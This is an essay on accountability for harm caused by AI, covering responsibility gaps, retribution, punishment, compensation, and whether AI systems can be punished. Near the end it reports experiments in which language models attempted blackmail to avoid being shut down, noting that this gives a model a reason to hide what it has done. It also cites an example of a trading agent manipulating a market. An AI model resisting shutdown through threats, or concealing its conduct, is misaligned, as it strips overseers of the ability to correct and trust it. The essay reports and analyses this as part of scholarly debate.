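# Accountability for Harm Done by AI: Punishable Agents and Traceable Design Decisions

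## What accountability consists of

Accountability for harm done by AI concerns who must answer when an AI system injures someone, what answering involves, and what must follow. These questions are difficult to settle when, for example, a self-driving car with nobody at the wheel strikes and kills a pedestrian on an unlit road. The car's software had learned to recognise people from recorded examples, and it failed to recognise her. No engineer wrote an instruction to keep going. Within a month the company finds that the examples included too few people on dark roads, retrains the software and updates every car it runs.

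On one view, the company has accounted for the death because it traced the failure to a choice its staff made, explained that choice and corrected it. On another view, nobody has accounted for it, because nobody has faced punishment and perhaps nobody deserves to. People who argue about such cases often treat who deserves blame, who should pay, and what would make the next car safer as a single question, but the answers can differ. The engineer who picked the examples may deserve very little blame while the company still owes the family a great deal of money, and the best safety measure might be a testing rule that only a regulator could impose.

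Courts have begun to settle such questions case by case. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes US courts applying several separate legal doctrines to AI companies, including product liability, with no common account of why one party is accountable rather than another.

The car in the example has an *automated driving system*, which is designed to do the whole driving task within set conditions. Companies sometimes test such systems with a human backup operator on board. *Driver assistance* steers and brakes, but a human driver must keep watching the road. A *developer* sets a system's objective, selects its data and trains it. A *deployer* puts the system to work and chooses its setting, users and safeguards. The developer and deployer are often different companies. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an *AI agent* as a system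 that pursues an open-ended goal through many steps with little human intervention, usually with a language model doing the reasoning. A *design decision* is any human choice that shapes what a system does, including choices about staffing, marketing and the release date as well as the code.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is *causally* responsible because she played a part in the events that killed them. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also *morally* responsible, which in the chapter's terms means she is a rightful candidate for disapproval or punishment, whether or not any punishment follows. Everyone agrees that the driverless car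 is causally responsible for the pedestrian's death, but they dispute whether anyone is morally responsible for it.

*Liability* is a legal duty to bear a cost, usually by paying damages. It can exist without moral fault, since under strict liability a defendant owes damages even if it took reasonable care. *Accountability* is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can judge it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises, argued that people looking for who is liable stop once they have found someone to blame and to pay, and excuse everyone else, whereas accountability extends to everyone connected with the outcome. She overstated the contrast slightly, since courts do divide damages among several defendants, but she was right that people can lose interest in what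 happened once one party has paid.

### The parts of an accountability relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the landholders of England to give a count of what they possessed, and in the modern sense one party still owes an account to another. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the government of the European Union, defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Nguyen and colleagues adopt this definition for AI, and Kun (2025) uses a very similar one in *Can AI be Accountable?*.

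The word "may" matters in that definition because Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to sanction but can still be very effective at securing redress. Bad publicity and forced resignation both count as consequences. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, since a company could post its crash data online without anyone having the standing to question it.

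Bovens's definition covers several functions, and an arrangement can perform one of them well and another not at all. Splitting the definition into five parts makes it easier to test.

| Part | What it takes | In the driverless-car case |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Someone keeps evidence of what happened and why, and must produce it | Sensor logs, software version, test results, the papers behind the decision to release |
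| Attribution | Someone connects the harm to particular people, companies or choices | The shortage of night-time examples, and whoever accepted it |
| Judgment | A forum measures the conduct against a standard | Whether a careful company would have tested on unlit roads |
| Consequence | The actor bears a cost, or stands to | Damages, a fine, a lost licence, a dismissal, prison |
| Repair | Someone makes good the loss as far as possible and changes what caused it | Money for the family, retrained software in the fleet |

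Up to and including consequence, this list closely follows one by the political scientist Johan Olsen, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the means to sanction it. This list adds repair. Bovens treats learning and reparation mostly as benefits of accountability, but they form a separate part here because the sharpest disagreement about AI is whether repair can work without consequence. A single payment can provide both repair and consequence, since damages make up some of the family's loss and cost the company money. With insurance, though, the family can be paid while the company loses little.

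### Control and knowledge

Blaming someone for a harm requires more than showing that they caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the usual conditions to Aristotle. The action must originate in the agent, without external compulsion, and the agent must be aware of what she is doing or bringing about. Philosophers now call these the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition, and usually treat each as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

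The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, but most philosophers think it doesn't if the ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button.

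The control condition is harder to apply to a system that learns its behaviour. Hilbert explains that people used to program a computer by giving it a recipe, whereas in machine learning they give it data and a goal, and the computer works out the recipe. The developer therefore controls the goal and the data but does not directly choose the resulting rule. The Stanford entry on computing gives the example of a system trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which the wolves stand in snow and the huskies in towns. The system may learn to detect snow, and then label a wolf in a town a husky. Somebody chose the pictures that led to this rule, although nobody decided that snow should indicate a wolf.

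Whether that leaves enough control for blame depends on which moment one considers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash, but the chapter argues that the driver is still responsible for deciding to drive while knowing that a seizure was possible. The comparison applies well to a company that puts a car on the road knowing how such cars fail, but only because the driver knew about the epilepsy, so the argument for blame depends mostly on the knowledge condition.

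Knowledge is the hardest condition to establish for learning systems. Hilbert puts the number of possible inputs in a single full-length prompt to GPT-4, a retired OpenAI language model, at about 10<sup>640,000</sup>, so nobody can check how such a model will respond to each one. The developer of the car was in a similar position. It surely knew that the car might one day hit a pedestrian, but not that the car would fail to detect this pedestrian in this light. Some philosophers think blame requires a belief that exactly this kind of event could result, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. Developers will seldom qualify for blame under the stricter standard and will nearly always qualify under the looser one. Much of the debate over "responsibility gaps", harms for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility, depends on which standard is used.

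The loose reading is closer to how people treat other dangers. A builder who leaves a pit uncovered is not excused by failing to foresee who would fall in. But the loose reading has its own problem. Every motorist knows that driving can kill, so we can't use such general knowledge to tell careful drivers from careless ones. That requires a standard for what a person who knows of the risk should do about it.

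Hilbert grades blame by how specific the maker's choice was. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result has chosen that result, while someone who makes a fair die has chosen only the odds. The fair die's maker is accountable for whether those odds were acceptable and whether users were warned.

### Punishment, compensation and correction

*Punishment* imposes a penalty on the wrongdoer and condemns what they did. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says it usually aims to prevent a repeat and to affirm that the victim's treatment was morally wrong. *Compensation* makes up for the victim's loss and does not require a finding of wrongdoing. Hilbert notes that about six in ten awards from the US vaccine injury fund come from settlements, in which the government does not decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. *Correction* changes the system to protect the next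 user or pedestrian.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, distinguishes retraining a faulty model from punishment. A model update is engineering feedback that alters an artefact, while a sanction alters the future of the person who acted. The human operator knows this beforehand and may act differently because of it, but the model has no career or professional standing to protect.

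The handbook chapter argues that correcting an AI can often achieve what people want from punishment. If a programmer can fix a fault so that it does not recur, prevention does not require punishing anyone. This holds for faults already found, but it does not explain why a company would spend money looking for faults before anyone dies, which is the harder part of prevention. The chapter also suggests that a funeral can serve punishment's symbolic purpose of honouring the victim's worth. But a funeral does the same for someone killed by lightning, and the pedestrian's family may want acknowledgement that someone wronged her.

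### The rival views

The *punishability view* is the claim that there is no accountability for a harm unless some agent is a fitting target of punishment for it. Its clearest source is *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007), a philosophy article about autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as an appropriate object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. Punishment, he says, requires a target that can suffer in a way other people would find morally compelling. A machine that cannot suffer in that way cannot be responsible, and if the humans around it lacked control over what it did, there may be no one who is responsible. Sparrow's conclusion was about moral responsibility for killing in war, so extending it to every kind of accountability, for cars and chatbots as well as weapons, needs its own defence.

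*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also holds that punishment cannot make a machine suffer in the human sense, but concludes from this that blaming the machine is no substitute for the accountability of the people who create and deploy it.

The *traceability view* is the claim that accountability is achieved when people can trace a harm to identifiable human design decisions, and can explain and correct those decisions. Hilbert supplies its main premise, that people made deliberate choices at every layer of an existing machine-learning system, from the objective to the safeguards. He goes further than the view does, because he also wants courts to use the trace to apportion liability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) puts more emphasis on correction. It accepts that accountability can support sanctions and blame, but describes the broader purpose of accountability as learning,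 trust, transparency and better future behaviour.

A position between these two is that accountability requires someone who can be made to bear a loss, but not someone who deserves to suffer. A company can lose money or a licence even though it cannot feel pain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends this idea by drawing on the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that an owner could grant a slave to do business with. An AI agent might likewise have to carry registered capital or insurance against the damage it may do. Such a fund would compensate victims, but whether it made anyone more careful would depend on who had to refill it. DeBardeleben, who expects the burden to fall on organisations, adds that it has to take the form of limits and checks on what the system may do before any harm occurs, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

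Bovens's definition fits this middle position best. It requires possible consequences, which a trace alone does not supply, and it counts many things as consequences that no one would call punishment. Someone who insists on punishment, or who is content with correction, is therefore departing from the ordinary concept and should say why. This doesn't refute either rival, since a definition written for European officials cannot settle what a grieving family is owed.

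Small changes to the driverless-car case show how the three views differ. In the original version, the fault is found and fixed, and nobody pays for anything except the engineering time. Only on the traceability view has the company accounted for the death. Suppose that a court then questions the company, finds that every engineer took reasonable care, and orders the company to pay the family a large sum under a rule of strict liability. The company has now accounted for the death on the middle view as well. A defender of the punishability view would still disagree, and would have to explain what condemning a particular person or company would add for the family or for the next pedestrian.

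## The argument that no one can be responsible

The punishability view would have few practical consequences if somebody deserved punishment for every harm. But Andreas Matthias, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, have argued that nobody deserves punishment for some of the harms these machines cause. Much of the later debate is about which premise of their argument is false.

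### Machines that learn

People ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its manufacturer and its operator. Matthias explains this division by control in *The responsibility gap* (2004). An operator who knows what the machine will do, from the manufacturer's manual or from common knowledge, takes on responsibility for the results by using it. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

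A machine that learns on the job upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The lift no longer has the settings with which it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Nor was the delay exactly a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. In a more worrying example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power and injures a small child. The argument runs as follows:

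1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they do in a given case.
3. Therefore it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
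5. Therefore there will be more and more harms for which the usual ways of assigning responsibility fail.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. His argument is much stronger against blaming someone for an accident than against making someone pay for it. A legislature can impose strict liability on a manufacturer that had no control over the accident, and Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

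The premise about changing rules is also strongest for machines that keep learning while customers use them. The driverless car learned from recorded examples before its release, so the company could have tried that version of the software on dark roads. Matthias also argues that nobody can read what a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a mass of adjustable numbers) has learned. Testers can only feed it examples and see what comes out. This does limit control, but testers can still learn a good deal about how the car behaves on dark roads by trying it there.

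In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it did not advertise their dangers properly. He sets this aside as a different point, but the main reply to his argument starts from it. Nineteen years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, so he doesn't seem to regard the gap as purely a problem of unpredictable software.

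### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow asks readers to imagine an aircraft, directed by an AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. There is no targeting error. The AI has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow looks for someone to charge here:

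1. It is permissible to use a type of weapon only if it is typically possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the buyer of the system's limits, and in any case they could neither predict nor control the choices of a system that learns from experience.
3. The commander is not responsible, because once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its choice but do not determine it.
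4. The machine is not responsible, because a responsible agent must be a fitting target of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer as punishment requires.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

The fourth premise, which contains the punishability view, matters less to the argument than one might expect. Sparrow uses the punishment test only to rule out the machine. He clears the programmers and the commander on the separate ground that they lacked control. Someone who rejected the punishment test would still have to explain which human was responsible for the bombing.

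His defence of the first premise also suggests that punishment is not essential. He argues that killing an enemy without anyone accepting responsibility treats him like vermin, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. They might learn this from a court martial or from a frank inquiry that punished nobody.

The weakest premise is that the commander is not responsible. Officers who fire long-range artillery accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that they are responsible when it does. He also agrees that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery in this respect. He argues that a fully autonomous weapon is different because it is more than unpredictable, and *could* attack the wrong target in some richer sense. But he admits that this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious",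 which makes it weak support for the premise.

Sparrow's best illustration is the child soldier. Children make their own decisions, so the officers who send them into battle do not control them, but the children are too young to be responsible for what they do. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible when child armies kill civilians. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses almost the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. An officer gives a child a weapon, and the child kills civilians. According to the chapter, most people would hold the officer responsible, because he acted knowing that such things might happen and that he could not control them. The chapter is surely right about the officer, and if anything his lack of control over the child makes his decision worse.

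### The wish for retribution

Suppose that the argument succeeds anyway. Victims will still want someone to suffer for what happened, and Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), calls the mismatch between that wish and the absence of anyone who deserves it a *retribution gap*. He separates it from a gap in compensation, which can arise because injured people who sue often have to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Strict liability or a public insurance fund would deal with that. The retribution gap is harder to close:

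1. When an agent causes harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish.
2. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm, so people will look to the robots or their makers.
3. Often neither will deserve retribution. The robots lack the necessary mental capacities, and the makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it.
4. Therefore people will often want a punishment that nobody deserves.

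Danaher holds that people deserve retribution only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so his gap is wider than the one Matthias described. If the driverless car's engineers were merely careless in choosing their examples, the family has a good claim to damages, but by Danaher's standard nobody deserves retribution. Large teams make this worse, since each member's share of the blame may be tiny compared with a death.

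He concedes that a strict retributivist, who wants people punished only when they deserve it, should see no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. But frustrated people may find scapegoats, or lose trust in the courts and turn to vigilantism. He adds that the public may also become more willing to listen to reformers who dislike retribution, which those reformers would welcome.

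This argument depends on whether people want retribution when a machine does the harm. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's bombing example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after attention and language checks. Participants read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a factory and that its pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers instead. Some were told that the pilot was an experienced human, and the others that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

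The table gives the effect of replacing the human pilot with the AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | Fall in the pilot's responsibility | Rise in the general's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
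| All | 307 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The AI pilot got less blame than the human one, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall and in the United States and Germany. In Japan it was indistinguishable from the midpoint. The general got more blame for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human one. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the result was about the same whether the pilot was an AI or a human.

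Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher, and it does show that people still assign blame where some philosophers think nobody is to blame. But participants were asked about responsibility, not punishment, and had no chance to blame the company that built the AI pilot. There is also little sign that they felt a gap, since they found someone or something to blame. The more immediate danger is that people blame the wrong party. Participants blamed the general who sent the AI less than they blamed the human pilot, and Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues which found that superiors escape more punishment by delegating to machines than to people.

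Two other sets of experiments did cover punishment. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) ran two studies, with 3,559 participants in all, on whether the law should treat machines as legal persons. Participants wanted to punish automated agents but denied that these agents had any mental states. This is hard to reconcile with retribution, which is supposed to be a response to a guilty mind. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021) describes three studies of a robot that admits to wrongdoing. In the two online studies, participants saw the robot on video and showed some willingness to punish it. In the third, held in a laboratory, participants wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. People may be more willing to punish a robot when they respond online.

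People's wish to blame a robot also depends on features that ought not to matter. Danaher cites experiments in which people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing, and blamed robots more the more human they looked. A manufacturer could exploit this by building a human-looking machine that doesn't explain its actions, so that people blame the machine instead of the manufacturer.

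The wish for retribution may also be a poor guide to what anyone should do. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, offers a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that removes the reason to trust it. If the argument works, the feeling that someone must suffer for the pedestrian's death does not justify making anyone suffer. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that this answers Danaher, who worried about how the public will behave, because a debunked wish can still lead to vigilantism. She prefers a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Königs that sanctions aimed only at preventing future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice. The psychological research Danaher relies on counts against this prediction, since it found people unlikely to support alternatives to punishment that ignore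 what offenders deserve. But that research is disputed, and Kneer and Christen call the evidence that people are born retributivists mixed.

### The decision to deploy

The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who release an unpredictable machine control that act, even if they control nothing afterwards. The handbook chapter extends its argument about the driver with epilepsy to AI, concluding that anyone who weighs the risk that an autonomous car will hit a cyclist and goes ahead has accepted responsibility for it.

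The chapter names the car's occupant and the commander who deploys a weapon as the most obvious culprits. This is implausible when the occupant is a passenger who hailed a driverless taxi. The passenger knows that crashes happen but, unlike the company, has seen none of the test results and could not act on them.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing something may go wrong is not enough to make a person responsible when it does. A traveller who takes sensible precautions knows that muggers exist, but is not responsible for being mugged. A careful motorist who knows that driving can kill would be a better example, since the traveller risks only himself and the mugger is to blame. So knowing about a risk makes a person responsible only if nobody should have taken that risk, or if the person took it without proper care.

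Criminal law draws the line in a similar way. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Danaher discusses doctrines collected by the legal scholar Neha Jain. In one example, Grace mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The law treats the boy as an innocent agent and Grace as the poisoner, so it can still hold someone responsible when harm passes through a person who cannot be. But Grace intended the death, and where nobody intended the harm, prosecutors must prove recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, or negligence, which means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

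Military law goes further with command responsibility, which holds commanders responsible for crimes by their troops that they should have known about and failed to prevent. Danaher considers extending this to senior managers of companies that release robots. It would encourage caution, and managers would know the terms in advance. But he warns of the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A rule strict enough to ensure that someone is always held responsible will sometimes punish people who don't deserve it, as Sparrow feared would happen to the commander.

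According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the supposed responsibility gap is really a *control gap*, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally tolerable. On this view, any harm from a machine below that level of risk is an accident like any other, and nobody is responsible for it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is no less to blame for a wrong he does commit. Their reply assumes that a machine can do wrong as an employee can, which most people in the debate deny.

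A better answer is that a low average risk can hide a particular fault that would have been easy to find. A car might kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still fail on unlit roads because nobody bothered to record any. Matthias made a related point about lifts. The fact that 97% of them run close to their best performance does not settle who is responsible for the one that fails.

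### Explaining and apologising without blame

So far "responsible" has meant open to blame. The philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think this usage has misled people, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps where Matthias saw one. Kneer and Christen summarise all four. A *culpability gap* exists when nobody is a fair target of blame or legal liability. A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot understand and explain what they did together with an AI system. A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision. An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duties towards others, or are unable or unmotivated to meet them.

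Only the culpability gap follows from the premises about control. An engineer who could not have prevented the pedestrian's death can still help to explain it and have duties to the next pedestrian. This supports the traceability view, which needs explanation and correction but not a culprit. However, *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, objects that the four gaps are different problems with different causes, and that closing the other three would not close the culpability gap. For example, rules that force agencies to explain their AI's decisions may improve public accountability but still leave no one to blame.

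Others deny that there is a gap. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, holds that the alleged gap can be addressed once we recognise that "responsibility" covers several practices. One of these is giving reasons, so people may be able to respond properly to a harm even where blame is inappropriate. The overview's answer is that one practice cannot always replace another. An explanation may not satisfy someone who wants redress, and whether it satisfies the dead woman's family depends on what they were asking for.

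Another way to fill the gap is for someone to take responsibility for the harm. Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI has caused simply by declaring that they take responsibility, much as a person can give permission by saying so. Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. Neither asks people to accept criminal punishment. Someone who takes responsibility owes the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology or help, and can apologize sincerely without admitting guilt.

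An engineer who takes responsibility gives the family something that an insurer's cheque does not, but if doing so is voluntary, she can also decline. Gogoshin describes the philosopher Elinor Mason's account, in which taking responsibility is not a duty, makes sense within personal relationships, and extends only to actions that are genuinely one's own. A company has no such relationship with a stranger it has injured, and the car's failure was not any engineer's own action. Goetze's version avoids this problem by making it a duty to take responsibility. It is less clear what happens if the engineer refuses, since people can blame her only for her silence afterwards and not for the death.

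### Harm after reasonable care

None of these replies removes the gap completely. According to the handbook chapter, there may be no one responsible for a harm that nobody could or should have foreseen. The overview describes a test, proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, for telling such cases from ordinary misfortune. There is a gap when an agent of a very limited kind does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

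In the driverless car example, the test excludes most of the cases people argue about. If an attentive human driver would also have hit the pedestrian, her death was the kind of misfortune that has always happened on roads. If the company skipped night-time testing to save money, somebody was at fault and there is no gap. The test leaves only the case in which a human driver would have been to blame, because a competent one would have seen the woman, but the company tested on unlit roads as thoroughly as anyone knew how and its engineers and managers all took reasonable care.

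Such cases are probably less common than Matthias feared. Once a car has failed in a new way and other developers have heard about it, a company that ignores the failure cannot claim it was unforeseeable. But some cases will remain, because developers will also release systems with known faults that nobody yet knows how to remove. Sometimes they will be right to do so, if the alternative is human drivers who kill more people. On the punishability view, nobody can be held accountable for the deaths that follow.

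## Whether an AI system could be punished

When no human deserves punishment for a harm, the machine is the only candidate left. Sparrow ruled it out because he thought a machine could not suffer in the way punishment requires. But people punish for several reasons, and some of those reasons depend on suffering more than others do.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, which must involve "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant" and must respond to an offence. They then ask whether any proposed punishment does some good, whether its target is a fair one, and whether something else would work better.

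### Suffering and desert

Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve. It requires more of its target than other aims of punishment do, because the target must be capable of guilt and the penalty must leave it worse off. Abbott and Sarch assumed that AI systems have no conscious experience. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on the law of AI agents, leaves that question open. Nobody has shown that current systems suffer, and a judge could hardly decide how much suffering a sentence should impose if nobody can detect it.

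Abbott and Sarch offer two ways around this. One relies on the word "normally" in Hart's definition. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison to further his political aims, but his sentence was still a punishment. The other draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how plants of its kind live, even though it feels nothing. Deletion might be bad for an AI system in a similar sense.

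Neither argument is convincing. Prison is unpleasant for most humans, but nobody knows what, if anything, is unpleasant for language models. And if having a function were enough to have interests, unplugging a dishwasher would harm it.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot could deserve blame even if it felt no pain. It imagines a future military robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its judgement of such actions. On the essay's account, blame serves to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, and this robot could acknowledge its fault. The essay concedes that destroying or disabling the robot would not strictly be punishment, because the robot cannot be harmed in the relevant way, so it calls this "punishment*". People may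 need the pain of guilt to learn, but the robot would learn without it, so the essay considers it sadistic to still want the robot to hurt.

That is unfair to retributivists, who think a murderer's suffering is fitting, which is different from enjoying it. The essay also admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Punishing such robots would achieve nothing more.

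### Retraining, deletion and condemnation

Some purposes of punishment, such as reform and incapacitation, apply much better to AI systems than others. Engineers can retrain a faulty system or switch it off. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists corrective feedback and removal from operation among the purposes of sanctions on AI.

But retraining or deleting an AI system is not obviously punishment. The company in the driverless-car example would have retrained its software the same way if its engineers had found the fault in a simulator before anyone died. A fault is enough to justify retraining, whereas punishment is a response to an offence. Retraining also differs from a burglar's reform, because the burglar accepts reasons to stop, while retraining adjusts the numbers inside a model whether or not the model can represent what it did or why it was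 wrong. Deletion does incapacitate an AI system, but scrapping a car with bad brakes also incapacitates the car without punishing it.

Training involves penalties of a kind, since developers give bad outputs a low score and the model changes to produce fewer of them. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only to avoid the living room and may still urinate in the bedroom. A company that retrains a system after an accident therefore has to check that the system has learned the right lesson.

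A court could make deletion closer to punishment by ordering it together with a public finding of guilt. Such condemnation depends less on what the machine can feel than on how victims and the public respond. Abbott and Sarch discuss the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that taking revenge on robots can give their victims psychological satisfaction. People do seem ready to hold robots accountable. In an experiment described in The Gradient, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people they had lost a game, and 65% of them held it at least partly accountable.

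Abbott and Sarch reply that a popular punishment is not necessarily just, and that convicting a machine might suggest that it has the standing of a person. A company would also benefit if the court convicted its product instead of its managers.

A conviction also usually requires a guilty mind. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models of liability, one of which treats the AI system itself as the offender. Abbott and Sarch quote Hallevy's claim that convicting an AI system is no different in legal substance from convicting a corporation. Courts can attribute an employee's guilty mind to a corporation, and they could attribute a developer's guilty mind to an AI system. But prosecutors can charge such a developer directly. Legislators could instead create offences that require no guilty mind and apply them to AI systems. The usual objection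 to such offences is that they condemn innocent people, but this matters less when the defendant has no claim to fair treatment.

### Sensitivity to threats

Deterrence requires a target that knows about the penalty, wants to avoid it and can act differently because of it. Abbott and Sarch doubted that the AI systems of 2019 met these conditions, and thought that punishing one would mostly deter people. If a court destroyed a trading program, for example, its owner would lose income and other owners might take more care. But a fine on the owner would have the same effect, and the court would not have to pretend that the program was guilty.

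Agents built on language models are more promising targets for punishment. Arbel and colleagues point out that these agents already change their plans when an option has drawbacks, for instance by moving work to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. They also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This suggests that a model can treat shutdown as something to avoid when it plans, which is necessary for a threat of shutdown to work. But it also gives the model a reason to hide what it has done.

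In *'Hard AI crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) call such a system a *machina economica*, after the self-interested *homo economicus* of economics. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market even though its designer did their best to prevent it. They accept that nobody can meaningfully blame the agent, and propose a system of deterrence separate from criminal law.

In the economic theory of crime, an offender compares the gain from an offence, *g*, with the penalty, *s*, multiplied by the probability of getting caught, *p*, and breaks the law only if *g* > *ps*. Suppose that an agent could make $1 million by manipulating a market, and that regulators catch one manipulation in ten. A $5 million fine has an expected cost of only $500,000, so the fine would have to be at least $10 million to deter the agent.

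An agent that reasons in this way will break the law if the gain is large enough. Even with a $12 million fine, it would manipulate the market whenever it stood to gain $3 million. Abbott and Sarch suggest that programming a system to obey the law may be more effective than punishing it. This is fairly easy for a rule like stopping at red lights, but harder if the rule has unspecified exceptions for emergencies. Penalties may therefore be most useful where designers cannot spell out what they want to forbid.

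A fine will not deter an AI agent unless its designer has made it count fines as costs or given it goals that a fine would obstruct. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building a deterrence mechanism into AI agents. It concludes that only the humans who leave the mechanism out or who delegate to agents carelessly are fit to be punished. Whether an agent responds to threats is therefore a design decision for which people are accountable.

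### Copies and resets

A penalty also has to reach the system that caused the harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains why this is difficult. If the authorities punish an *instance*, meaning one running copy of a model, the user can open a new chat and commit the same crime again. If they punish the model itself, they also punish all the instances that did nothing wrong. Banning an agent's identification number fails if the user can get another. And because each new agent starts from scratch, the agent punished may have no record of the offence.

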